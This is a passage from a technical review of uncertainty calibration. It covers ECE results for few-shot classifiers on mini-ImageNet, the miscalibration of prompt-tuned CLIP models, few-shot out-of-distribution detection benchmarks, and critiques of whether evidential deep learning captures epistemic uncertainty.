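The table gives ECE in percentage points for 5-way tasks on *mini*-ImageNet. Arrows point from the original value to the value after fitting a temperature on validation episodes.

| Method | Backbone | Temperature fitted? | 1-shot | 5-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature transfer | Conv-4 | not stated | – | 36.8 |
| Prototypical network | Conv-4 | not stated | – | 3.5 |
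| Bayesian MAML | Conv-4 | not stated | – | 2.7 |
| Gaussian process, pairwise | Conv-4 | not stated | – | 0.8 |
| Gaussian process, logistic-softmax | Conv-4 | yes | – | 0.9 |
| Meta-Baseline | Conv-4 | not stated | 0.45 | 14.69 |
| Meta-Baseline, Bayesian evidential | Conv-4 | not stated | 0.11 | 3.59 |
| DeepEMD | ResNet-12 | not stated | 1.65 | 2.19 |
| DeepEMD, Bayesian evidential | ResNet-12 | not stated | 1.61 | 2.03 |
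| Linear classifier | Conv-4 | before → after | 8.54 → 3.56 | 7.48 → 2.88 |
| SimpleShot | Conv-4 | before → after | 33.45 → 3.82 | 45.81 → 3.35 |
| MetaQDA, averaged | Conv-4 | before → after | 4.32 → 2.33 | 2.92 → 0.45 |
| NIW-Meta | Conv-4 | before → after | 2.68 → 1.47 | 1.88 → 0.32 |
| Linear classifier | WideResNet | before → after | 33.23 → 4.93 | 36.84 → 2.31 |
| SimpleShot | WideResNet | before → after | 39.56 → 4.05 | 55.68 → 1.80 |
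| MetaQDA, averaged | WideResNet | before → after | 30.68 → 2.71 | 15.86 → 0.74 |
| NIW-Meta | WideResNet | before → after | 10.79 → 2.03 | 7.11 → 0.65 |

Ke, Cao and colleagues (2023) report the first five rows in *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-learning for Few-shot Classification*, and took the first four from Snell and Zemel. The before-and-after results come from Zhang and colleagues, and Kim and Hospedales added NIW-Meta to them.

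Feature transfer, which fits a new last layer to the support set without any practice episodes, had an ECE of 18.7 on the CUB bird photographs and 36.8 on *mini*-ImageNet. Bayesian MAML had ECEs of 1.8 and 2.7. The CUB value for feature transfer may be a copying error, since a Gaussian process in the same table has the same ECE and maximum error, but that wouldn't affect the *mini*-ImageNet comparison.

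Results from ordinary meta-learners weaken this apparent support for Bayesian averaging. Prototypical networks, which assign a query to the nearest class mean and do no averaging over classifiers, had an ECE of 3.4 on CUB and 3.5 on *mini*-ImageNet. Matching networks, which compare the query with each support image, had ECEs of 2.3 and 1.9. Like Bayesian MAML, both methods are trained with log loss on queries in practice episodes.

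A comparison within one Bayesian method supports the same conclusion. Snell and Zemel trained a Gaussian process with two objectives. The first measures how well the model explains all the labels in an episode together, and the second measures how well it predicts the query labels from the support set. With the logistic-softmax output, ECE on CUB was 37.1 under the first objective and 2.4 under the second, and on *mini*-ImageNet it was 27.7 and 2.6. Both versions average over plausible functions, so the averaging can't explain the difference.

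The first objective can work, since it gave an ECE of 2.6 on both datasets when used with pairwise comparisons. Logistic-softmax needs more adjustment because its design favors low confidence. It passes each output through a function that runs from 0 to 1, then divides by the sum. A neutral output becomes 0.5, so in a 5-way task with four neutral classes, even an infinite output for the fifth class gives a probability of only 1/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 0.33. The model can give a high probability only if the other outputs are far below zero. Ke and colleagues added a temperature inside this function and shifted the outputs down by 5 at test time, which makes the function behave almost like softmax. They also tuned a temperature on validation data before measuring ECE, and got 0.5 on CUB. They made all three changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

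### What remains after temperature scaling

Anyone with enough labelled classes to run practice episodes can also fit a temperature, so the fair comparison is between scaled methods. On 5-shot tasks with the WideResNet backbone, NIW-Meta's calibration error is 48.6 points lower than SimpleShot's before scaling and 1.2 points lower after. On 1-shot tasks, the gap shrinks from 28.8 points to 2.0. SimpleShot with a temperature is also better calibrated on this backbone than NIW-Meta without one, with errors of 4.05 against 10.79 on 1-shot tasks and 1.80 against 7.11 on 5-shot tasks.

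Comparing against SimpleShot exaggerates NIW-Meta's advantage, because SimpleShot's raw confidence was never meant to be meaningful. Against the linear classifier on Conv-4, a more demanding baseline, NIW-Meta's lead falls from 5.9 to 2.1 points with one example and from 5.6 to 2.6 with five, so between a third and a half of the lead remains.

Temperature scaling can also reveal more of the benefit of averaging. On WideResNet with one example, averaging over class means and spreads lowered MetaQDA's ECE by only 0.5 points compared with using the best estimate. With temperature scaling applied to both versions, the difference was 1.2 points (2.71 with averaging, 3.94 without). A single temperature corrects the general level of confidence for all queries, but it can't reproduce how averaging changes which queries get more doubt than others.

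If Zhang and colleagues measured ECE on 600 episodes, as they did accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.5 points by chance. Scaled 5-shot values between 0.3 and 0.9 in the table are therefore too close to that level to rank MetaQDA and NIW-Meta. If these values pool the queries of all episodes, we also can't tell from them whether a method adapts its confidence to a particular support set, which is where averaging should improve most on a single temperature.

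### Test tasks from another domain

What a model learns from practice episodes holds for new tasks only if new classes behave like the old ones. Ke and colleagues collected 5-shot results for two changes of domain in 2024, all with Conv-4. In one, the models trained on *mini*-ImageNet and met bird species in testing. In the other, they trained on Omniglot, a set of characters from many alphabets, and met EMNIST's handwritten letters and digits. The first column repeats the results without a change of domain:

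| Method | *mini*-ImageNet | *mini*-ImageNet to birds | Omniglot to EMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature transfer | 36.8 | 27.5 | 0.4 |
| Prototypical network | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Matching network | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Bayesian MAML | 2.7 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Gaussian process, pairwise | 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Gaussian process, mirror descent | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Moving to birds roughly doubled the calibration error of Bayesian MAML and more than doubled that of the pairwise Gaussian process, though both stayed far below feature transfer. The prototypical network's calibration improved, perhaps because a drop in accuracy offset some of its under-confidence. The ranking changed completely on EMNIST. Feature transfer had the lowest ECE, with an accuracy of 86%, while Bayesian MAML had an ECE of 9 points and an accuracy of 65%. The mirror-descent method, a Gaussian process with a faster fitting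 procedure, did well in both tests.

Tuning a temperature raises the same difficulty. The logistic-softmax process with a tuned temperature had an ECE of only 0.7 when the test domain changed to birds. That result is less impressive if the validation episodes also contained birds, because the temperature would then have been tuned on labels from the new domain.

MetaQDA's cross-domain results cover only accuracy. With WideResNet, 5-shot accuracy was 84.3% on *mini*-ImageNet, 71.8% on birds and 50.8% on car models. If average confidence stayed at 84%, the classifier would be over-confident by 12 points on birds and 33 on cars. Confidence probably also falls on unfamiliar images, but we can't tell by how much from accuracy alone.

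Snell and Zemel also added severe noise to the support and query images to imitate a change of equipment. Here the Brier score is more informative than ECE, because a classifier that gives all five classes a probability of 0.2 always scores 0.8. On noisy bird photographs, most methods scored slightly better (lower) than that. Bayesian MAML scored 0.905 at 23% accuracy, about what a classifier would score at that accuracy with 52% confidence on every query. A variant scored 1.133 at 20% accuracy, which corresponds to a confidence of about 72%.

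Snell and Zemel conclude that Bayesian methods tend to be robust to noise because they average over many hypotheses. Their pairwise Gaussian process is consistent with this, with a score of 0.771, but Bayesian MAML had the worst scores in the comparison, though it had been among the best calibrated on clean images. Averaging 20 copies of a network doesn't help if they are all wrong in the same way. Snell and Zemel's reimplementation of Bayesian MAML, which was limited to the last layer, may also have worsened its scores.

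These comparisons date from 2021 to 2024, and most use a backbone that was already small at the time. Kim and Hospedales also measured accuracy with DINO, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels. With the smaller version of DINO, accuracy on 1-shot *mini*-ImageNet tasks was 93.1% for a prototypical network, 93.4% for NIW-Meta and 92.0% for MetaQDA. MetaQDA's learned prior had put it ahead of simpler classifiers on older features, but it gave no accuracy advantage here. The calibration results for Conv-4 and WideResNet may not carry over to features like DINO's either.

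## How reliable are vision-language models adapted with a few examples?

A vision-language model can classify images using only the names of the classes, whereas a nearest-mean classifier needs at least one labelled image of each class. Even without any labelled images, the model's confidence often nearly matches its accuracy. Adapting it with a few labelled images makes it more accurate on the classes they show but can leave it badly over-confident on other classes. These images also improve out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in the standard test, but the improvement can vanish when the OOD images resemble the known classes.

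### A classifier made from class names

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two together on images and text from the web, so that an image and its description get similar features. To build a classifier, a user writes a description such as "a photo of a finch" for each class. The model compares the image's features v with each description's features $t_k$ by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and then applies softmax:

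$$p_k = \frac{\exp(100\cos(v, t_k))}{\sum_j \exp(100\cos(v, t_j))}$$

Suppose a 5-way task has a similarity of 0.27 for the finch and 0.24 for each of the other four birds. The factor of 100 turns the difference of 0.03 into 3, which gives the finch a probability of 0.83. A difference of 0.04 would give it 0.93, so small shifts in the descriptions change confidence a lot.

Prompt tuning uses labelled images to improve the descriptions. CoOp, the basic method, replaces "a photo of a" with learned vectors and keeps both encoders frozen. With 16 vectors, it trains only about 8,200 numbers. Adapters also keep the encoders frozen, but work on their output. Tip-Adapter, for example, stores the features of the labelled images and compares each query with them.

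### Over-confident on some classes, under-confident on others

The learned vectors can be placed in front of any class name, so a tuned prompt can also be used for classes without labelled images. To test this, researchers split each dataset's classes in half, tune the prompt on a few images from each class in one half, and test it on both halves. They call the halves "base" and "novel" classes, but "tuned" and "new" are clearer names because the base classes here are the ones with few labels.

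In *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and Wei (2024) compared CoOp with KgCoOp, which adds a penalty that keeps the tuned descriptions close to the original ones. On a dataset of car models, CLIP was almost perfectly calibrated before tuning. CoOp kept it calibrated on the classes used for tuning but made it over-confident on new classes. KgCoOp made it under-confident on the classes used for tuning but kept it calibrated on new ones.

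They attribute both errors to how far apart the class descriptions lie. Ordinary training lowers an image's similarity to every wrong description. Because the image features are fixed, this pushes the descriptions apart. All classes share the learned vectors, so the descriptions of new classes spread apart too. Confidence then rises on both the tuned and the new classes, but accuracy rises only on the tuned ones. KgCoOp prevents this spreading, so its confidence stays near the original level while its accuracy on the tuned classes rises.

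Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, measured the same pattern on eleven datasets with 16 images per tuned class. MaPLe, a third method, learns vectors for both encoders. The "two penalties" are their own remedy:

| Method | Accuracy, tuned (%) | ECE, tuned | Accuracy, new (%) | ECE, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP without tuning | 69.50 | 3.58 | 74.30 | 4.43 |
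| CoOp | 81.00 | 6.35 | 68.32 | 12.45 |
| CoOp, temperature scaling | 83.06 | 2.96 | 66.92 | 9.45 |
| CoOp, two penalties | 82.58 | 2.93 | 69.28 | 4.79 |
| KgCoOp | 81.18 | 6.02 | 73.67 | 3.71 |
| MaPLe | 82.41 | 3.19 | 75.17 | 5.76 |
| MaPLe, two penalties | 82.75 | 2.78 | 75.14 | 4.23 |

These results only partly fit Wang and colleagues' explanation. CoOp's accuracy on new classes fell by 6 points, so some of its over-confidence there comes from extra mistakes rather than higher confidence. KgCoOp's confidence on the tuned classes must have changed, because if it had stayed fixed, the accuracy gain of nearly 12 points would have produced an ECE of at least 8, and the measured ECE is 6.

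### Penalties on margins and descriptions

The remedy of Sharifdeen and colleagues, published in February 2026, adds two terms to the training loss. For each labelled image i, the margin $m_i$ is the raw output for the correct class minus the highest output for a wrong one. The first term rewards a large average margin and penalises variation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha\,\text{mean}(m_i) + \beta\,\text{Var}(m_i)$$

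A large average margin is meant to prevent under-confidence on tuned classes, and low variance among the margins is meant to prevent isolated spikes of confidence. Margins of 2 and 2 have the same average as margins of 0 and 4, but only 0 and 4 raise the loss, because they vary.

The other term compares the tuned descriptions with CLIP's original ones through their mean μ and covariance Σ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{moment}} = \|\mu_{\text{tuned}} - \mu_{\text{CLIP}}\|^2 + \|\Sigma_{\text{tuned}} - \Sigma_{\text{CLIP}}\|^2$$

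This keeps the descriptions centred and spread out as before, but lets individual ones move. It doesn't tie a class to its own original description, so swapping the features for "cat" and "dog" would leave the term at zero. Only the classification loss prevents such a swap.

On new classes, the penalties improve calibration by a large and fairly consistent amount. CoOp's average ECE fell from 12.45 to 4.79, and ECE fell on nine of the eleven datasets. On tuned classes, the average overstates the typical improvement. One dataset of aircraft models, where ECE fell from 25.70 to 4.96, accounts for over half of the total improvement, and ECE rose on five of the other ten. Temperature scaling did equally well on the tuned classes but left an ECE of 9.45 on the new classes, where the penalties are clearly better. The temperature scaling results probably come from a separate training run, because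 their accuracy differs from CoOp's and rescaling alone cannot change accuracy.

Almost all of that benefit seems to come from the moment term. In an ablation with MaPLe on ten datasets, Sharifdeen and colleagues report an average ECE on new classes of 5.09 with the margin term alone, but the ten values they list average 6.15, the same as MaPLe without any penalty. Adding the moment term lowers the average to 4.48. This agrees with their warning that the margin term can worsen calibration on new classes, since it also widens the gap when the leading class is wrong.

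Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, proposed a geometric alternative in October 2026. One of its terms pushes each tuned description away from its nearest neighbour. The other penalises the squared angle between each tuned description and its own original, so swapping two classes would be costly. They justify the first term with a bound on how strongly CLIP can prefer one class to another. If the two descriptions are an angle θ apart, then

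$$\left|\log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right| \le 200\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

They argue that descriptions that crowd together therefore cap the confidence. The bound is correct but too loose to show that crowding matters, though it may well. Two descriptions with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 18 degrees apart, and the bound still allows log-odds of about 31, which is near certainty. The angle would have to shrink to 1 degree for the bound to limit confidence to 0.85.

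The averages below cover nine tuning methods and ten datasets:

| Model and classes | No remedy | February penalties | M-PFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, tuned | 4.54 | 3.73 | 3.85 |
| CLIP, new | 5.98 | 4.21 | 3.86 |
| SigLIP, tuned | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.54 |
| SigLIP, new | 4.31 | 4.30 | 3.69 |

On CLIP, M-PFT's lead on new classes comes almost entirely from one tuning method, MMRL, whose ECE the February penalties raised from 3.72 to 6.10. Without MMRL, the averages are 3.97 and 3.91. The results on SigLIP, another vision-language model, are better evidence for M-PFT, which has the lower ECE on new classes for seven of the nine methods. However, untuned SigLIP had an ECE of 3.22 on those classes.

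Both groups used 16 images per class in their main tests and also tried 4, 8 and 32. Ahamed and colleagues warn that the gains may shrink with a single image per class.

When tuning barely changes accuracy, rescaling a model's confidence to its level before tuning can restore calibration. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* studies prompt tuning that uses no labels and adapts to one test image at a time. This tuning raised accuracy from 63.95% to 65.19%, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.33 to 11.30. Choosing a temperature that restored the original confidence lowered ECE to 4.28. The same correction would work poorly for few-shot tuning, because labelled images raise accuracy on the tuned classes by 12 points and the original confidence would then be too low.

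### A thousand known classes and four foreign collections

Researchers mostly test OOD detection on one large benchmark. The known classes are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, and the classifier gets 1, 4 or 16 labelled images of each, so "16-shot" means 16,000 labels. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the four sources of OOD images: 10,000 nature photographs from iNaturalist, 10,000 scenes each from SUN and Places, and 5,640 pictures of textures. None of their classes is in ImageNet. CLIP may have seen many similar pictures on the web, so "OOD" here means only that an image fits none of the 1,000 class names.

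The usual baseline is Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which needs no labelled images. Its score is CLIP's highest class probability, computed without the factor of 100. In the 5-way example, the finch's score would be 0.205 instead of 0.83. Averaged over the four collections, MCM has an AUROC of 90.76 and an FPR95 of 42.82, which means that a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images also accepts about 43% of the foreign ones.

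Cai and colleagues report these averages, with FPR95 before the slash and AUROC after it:

| Method | No labels | 1 per class | 4 per class | 16 per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, MCM score | 42.82 / 90.76 | – | – | – |
| CLIP, patches added | 35.47 / 90.83 | – | – | – |
| CoOp, MCM score | – | 44.86 / 90.02 | 39.23 / 91.09 | 37.50 / 91.59 |
| CoOp, patches added | – | 37.12 / 90.24 | 32.76 / 91.23 | 31.91 / 91.32 |
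| LoCoOp | – | 32.27 / 92.30 | 29.41 / 93.05 | 29.01 / 93.26 |
| Local-Prompt | – | 34.05 / 92.69 | 27.45 / 93.71 | 24.88 / 94.40 |
| Mambo | – | 30.38 / 92.24 | 26.65 / 93.32 | 25.31 / 93.68 |

"Patches added" means that the score also counts the best match between a class description and any small region of the image. This change alone lowers FPR95 more than training CoOp on 16 labelled images per class does, though it hardly affects AUROC. LoCoOp uses patches during training. It finds regions of the labelled images that don't show the labelled object and trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all classes in those regions. Cai and colleagues' method, Mambo, learns a separate description of the background to find those regions more accurately.

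With one image per class, CoOp does slightly worse than CLIP does with none. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and Genest, 2025) lists a similar result from earlier publications, 44.91 for CoOp against 43.00 for CLIP. This 2-point difference is somewhat larger than the standard deviation between runs, which is 1.2 points for CoOp's average across datasets. Results on single datasets vary much more. For example, SCT, a variant of LoCoOp, has a one-shot FPR95 of 21 on iNaturalist with a standard deviation of 11.

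### Uncertainty from a Gaussian process

*GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) adds a measure of uncertainty to CLIP without gradient training. For each class, it fits a Gaussian process to the features of the K labelled images, with a target of 1 for every image. As a new image gets farther from those images in feature space, the predicted value falls from about 1 towards 0 and the variance rises. A second process is fitted in the same way to seven text descriptions of the class. The combined prediction gives the images a weight of 0.15 and the text 0.85.

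Softmax turns the combined values into probabilities. The score is the highest probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the largest and smallest variance among the classes:

$$\text{score} = \max_k p_k \left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\max} - \sigma^2_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\max} + \sigma^2_{\min}}\right)$$

A known image should be close to one class and far from the rest, so its variances should differ widely. If they range from 0.2 to 1.0, the factor is 1.67. A foreign image should be far from every class, so its variances should be similar. If they range from 0.9 to 1.0, the factor is only 1.05.

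The labelled images affect this variance less than the description suggests. Combining two independent predictions multiplies each variance by the square of its weight. The image weight of 0.15 becomes 0.0225 and the text weight of 0.85 becomes 0.7225, which is 32 times as large. Unless the image variances are far larger than the text variances, the uncertainty mostly reflects how the query relates to the text. Saito and colleagues tested image weights from 0.05 to 0.2 but did not test the two variances separately.

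With 1, 2 or 4 images per class, GP-Adapter performs about as well as MCM, so those labels bring no clear benefit. It overtakes MCM at 8 images. With 16 the results are:

| Foreign images | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, GP-Adapter | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, GP-Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist | 30.94 | 15.78 | 94.61 | 96.78 |
| SUN | 37.67 | 37.54 | 92.56 | 92.36 |
| Places | 44.76 | 42.32 | 89.76 | 90.37 |
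| Texture | 57.91 | 48.52 | 86.10 | 89.37 |
| Average | 42.82 | 36.04 | 90.76 | 92.12 |

Most of the gain comes from iNaturalist and Texture, and there is none on SUN. CLIP with patches added, which uses no labels, has a slightly better average FPR95 of 35.47 but a lower AUROC. With the older ResNet-50 backbone, GP-Adapter's advantage over MCM in FPR95 shrinks from 6.8 points to 2.7.

GP-Adapter is more useful when combined with prompt tuning. Adding it to LoCoOp lowered FPR95 from 33.38 to 30.23, and adding it to CoOp lowered it from 37.21 to 31.39. The variance factor helped GP-Adapter only a little on its own but helped the combination with CoOp a lot. Saito and colleagues suggest that it offsets the over-confidence that prompt tuning causes. That would fit the calibration results above, but they did not measure calibration.

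### Foreign images that resemble the known ones

A nature photograph or a texture is easy to tell from most ImageNet classes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also tested SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections much closer to ImageNet, and OpenImage-O, which is more varied. GOOD is their own method. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC:

| Foreign images | MCM, no labels | LoCoOp | GOOD |
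| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSB-hard | 88.77 / 64.41 | 90.27 / 63.16 | 88.78 / 64.41 |
| NINCO | 79.24 / 74.10 | 82.54 / 69.19 | 79.19 / 74.10 |
| OpenImage-O | 41.42 / 91.84 | 45.12 / 90.73 | 41.43 / 91.84 |

A threshold that accepts 95% of known images also accepts 89% of SSB-hard images, close to the 95% expected from random scores. LoCoOp clearly beats MCM on the standard collections but does worse than MCM on all three of these other collections. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learns from the few training images to recognise only some kinds of out-of-distribution input.

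GOOD adds a penalty on the difference between the tuned model's outputs and CLIP's original ones. It gives the penalty more weight on images where CLIP was confident, and the ordinary training loss more weight where CLIP was not. Vacuity weighting in RED also concentrates on uncertain examples, but it measures uncertainty by evidence, while GOOD uses CLIP's probability. On the standard test with one image per class, GOOD's weighting lowered FPR95 from 40.33 to 38.34. On the harder datasets the weighting did not help, and the penalty alone recovered what LoCoOp lost.

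GOOD's results on the three collections are within 0.05 points of MCM's, so it must rank those images almost exactly as untuned CLIP does. It therefore avoids the damage from tuning but doesn't benefit from the labels.

Cai and colleagues found even lower values on a similar group of close collections, with an average AUROC of 49 for LoCoOp and 52 for Mambo, which is chance level. Those figures may exaggerate the difficulty, because something in the set-up probably lowered all the scores. In the same experiment, LoCoOp averaged only 79 on iNaturalist, Texture and OpenImage-O, although in their main test it scored 96 on iNaturalist and 89 on Texture with 16 images per class. The ranking of MCM and LoCoOp can also change with the task. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, with a 10-class subset as foreign images, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 97.68 for MCM and 92.34 for LoCoOp. Cai and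 colleagues measured 98.74 for LoCoOp with four images per class.

### Calibration and detection on different models

None of these experiments measures both ECE and OOD detection on the same adapted model. The prompt-calibration studies report accuracy and ECE, while the detection studies report accuracy, FPR95 and AUROC. Ahamed and colleagues measure ECE on what they call out-of-distribution data, but these are altered versions of ImageNet whose images still belong to known classes.

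The detection scores can't be used as confidence estimates. With 1,000 classes and without the factor of 100, no image can get an MCM score above 0.007, yet CLIP classifies 68.5% of ImageNet images correctly. GP-Adapter's probabilities are similarly tiny. A user who wants both calibrated confidence and a detector would have to compute two numbers from the same model, and these results don't show how improving one affects the other. Keeping the descriptions close to CLIP's originals reduced over-confidence on new classes, and keeping the outputs close to CLIP's original outputs prevented losses on hard foreign images. One penalty might therefore serve both purposes, but these results don't test that.

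None of the CLIP experiments includes an evidential classifier, so there is no direct comparison with evidential weighting either. The few-shot tests of I-EDL and R-EDL used a WideResNet on *mini*-ImageNet and bird photographs. Their AUROCs of about 80 and the CLIP AUROCs above 90 come from different backbones, known classes and out-of-distribution images, so we can't tell from them which approach is better.

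## Does low evidence show that a model lacks knowledge?

If vacuity measures what a classifier doesn't know, it should be high with one example per class and fall as the user adds more. If each support image counts as one observation of its class, vacuity for a clear query in a 5-way task would be 0.83 with one example per class, 0.50 with five and 0.20 with twenty. But evidential networks learn to output whatever evidence minimises the training loss, and several theoretical papers argue that this loss doesn't reward evidence that matches the number of examples.

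### A coin tossed four times or four hundred

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) use a coin to explain the problem in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*. If three quarters of the tosses come up heads, the coin's true probability of heads is still very uncertain after four tosses but almost settled after 400. An evidential model of the coin has two classes, and each toss is one labelled example.

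Without a penalty, the squared-error loss of a model that predicts heads with probability 0.75 averages

$$0.375 + \frac{0.375}{S+1}$$

where S is the Dirichlet strength. The loss is lowest when S is infinite, so the best output is complete certainty, after four tosses as much as after 400.

The KL penalty prevents infinite evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence depend on the number of tosses. Evidential training applies the penalty to every example separately, so 400 tosses bring a hundred times as many penalties as four tosses do, along with a hundred times as many error terms. The best output therefore stays the same. For the logarithmic loss with a penalty on both classes, it is

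$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{f_k}{\lambda}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of tosses with outcome k and λ is the penalty's weight. The table compares the resulting vacuity with the value from counting:

| Tosses | Counting | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses would reproduce the counting column exactly. Bengs and colleagues consider shrinking λ as the data grow, but object that the uncertainty would then come from outside the model. With images, a single λ also can't suit every query, because the relevant number is how many training images resemble the query, and that varies.

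A penalty can also make a well-understood case look like ignorance. If a coin is fair, concentrating the distribution at 0.5 lowers the loss only slightly, so the penalty can keep the distribution spread out. Bengs and colleagues suggest reading such an output as "knowing the prediction does not matter". The dog-and-cat images, which had a vacuity of 0.92 at full penalty weight, were a similar case.

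Their formal argument requires that uncertainty fall on average as the sample grows, and that the distribution concentrate on the true probabilities in the limit. They offer proofs that the loss fails these requirements when there is no penalty, when λ is too large and when λ is too small. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the two proofs about λ, which take the entropy of a fully concentrated distribution to be zero instead of minus infinity. Once they correct this, the claim about small values fails. But they prove a stronger version of the claim about large values, that the distribution never fully concentrates for any positive λ, however much data there is.

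The algebra demonstrates this failure, although the results of the simulation by Bengs and colleagues seem to contradict it. For a fair coin with λ = 1, the entropy of the best output fell from 8.2 bits after 100 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, where the maximum is 9.97. Applying the penalty once to the whole sample, as Bayes' rule does, gives these values. Evidential training applies it to every toss, which would keep the entropy close to the maximum throughout.

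### Could a better loss fix this?

For ordinary probabilities, there are losses, called proper scoring rules, that are lowest in expectation when a person states their true belief. With squared error, for example, someone who believes that heads has a probability of 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 from stating 0.7 and 0.25 from stating 0.9.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a loss that rewards an honest distribution over probabilities. No loss that scores single outcomes can do this in the strict sense, where honesty must beat every alternative. Suppose Ann knows that a coin is fair, while Ben thinks every bias equally plausible. Both expect heads half the time, so they expect the same loss on the next toss from any given stated distribution. If Ann expects a lower loss from "certainly fair" than from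 "no idea", so does Ben, which gives him a reason to misstate his uncertainty.

Bengs and colleagues also try to prove the stronger result that broad classes of losses fail even if honesty only has to be at least as good as any alternative. Part of that theorem is too broad. In a two-class problem, the squared error of the mean prediction meets one set of its conditions, yet honesty is never worse than an alternative under this loss. But the loss does not depend on the spread of the distribution, so it gives no incentive to state ignorance either.

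Scoring several outcomes together would help tell Ann and Ben apart, because Ann expects two heads in a row with probability 1/4 and Ben with probability 1/3. Datasets with many labels per image, such as CIFAR-10H, provide several outcomes to score, but a support set normally has one label per image. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about one's own uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior.

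### What happens when the training set grows?

Shen and colleagues extend the coin calculation to images. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the ideal evidence for an image is its true class probabilities divided by λ. In a 5-way task with λ = 0.01, every image from the known classes then gets 100 units of evidence and a vacuity of 0.05.

They checked this by training several evidential methods on training sets of different sizes. Accuracy rose with more data, but the average epistemic uncertainty on test images hardly changed. They measured this uncertainty by mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions in the distribution.

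The theorem doesn't cover every method in the few-shot experiments. Shen and colleagues exclude I-EDL because its assumed noise depends on the evidence. They include the original evidential loss, but write it with a penalty on all classes. Sensoy and colleagues' version doesn't penalise the labelled class, so it sets no upper limit on the evidence for an unambiguous image. Neither I-EDL's noise assumption nor the unpenalised class introduces a term that depends on the number of examples.

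Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a standard for comparison. They repeatedly train an ordinary network on fresh datasets of the same size and record how much its predictions vary. That variation is the uncertainty due to having one particular dataset. For the two classes on a line, the standard deviation of a nearest-mean classifier's boundary across support sets would be 0.71 with one example per class, 0.32 with five and 0.16 with twenty.

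They tested evidential networks against this standard on a synthetic two-class problem with a single feature and 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples. Without a penalty, the evidential loss produced almost no spread at any of these training set sizes. With a penalty, the spread was wider but still far from the standard, especially where there were no training data. Varying the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.5 did not bring it much closer.

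They describe the penalty as setting a fixed "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set, which the network can only distribute among the examples. Their theorem is weak because it shows only that some value of λ gives the wrong distribution for some input. The experiment is more persuasive, although it is a single toy problem.

They also studied losses that, like Re-EDL's, depend only on the average probabilities and so do not determine the amount of evidence. In 40 runs with such a loss on the same 1,000 examples, the parameters of the learned distribution varied widely.

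As a remedy, Shen and colleagues measured the variation between networks and trained an evidential network to reproduce it. They trained 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80% of the data, and fitted a single evidential network to their predictions. Its uncertainty fell as the data grew, and on CIFAR-100 it detected OOD images better than the usual evidential methods.

The amount of uncertainty still depends on the chosen subset size, because subsets of 80% overlap heavily. The variance of a simple average across such subsets is only a quarter of its variance across fresh datasets. The method also needs several examples per class. In a 5-way 1-shot task, 80% of the support set is four images, so every network would be trained without one of the classes.

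### Evidence from nearby examples

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, accept the objection and replace λ with an estimate of how many training examples lie near the input. Their method, DIP-EDL, sets

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + n\,\hat p(x)\,\hat p(k \mid x)$$

when the prior has one unit per class. Here n is the number of training examples, $\hat p(x)$ is the estimated density of inputs around x and $\hat p(k \mid x)$ is the class probability from any ordinary classifier. Evidence is then low in sparse regions and grows in proportion to n everywhere else.

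In the example on the line, with true means at −1 and +1 and the density known exactly, vacuity behaves as it should:

| Examples per class | Vacuity at +1 | Vacuity at +10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The linear evidential layer in the earlier example did the opposite, with a lower vacuity at +10 than at +1.

Carlotti and colleagues prove that the distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities as the amount of data grows, provided that the estimates of density and class probability converge to their true values. This guarantee is for large samples, whereas a 5-way 1-shot task would require estimating a density from five points, each with hundreds of features. Even five examples per class were too few for Zhang and colleagues to fit a mean and spread without a prior.

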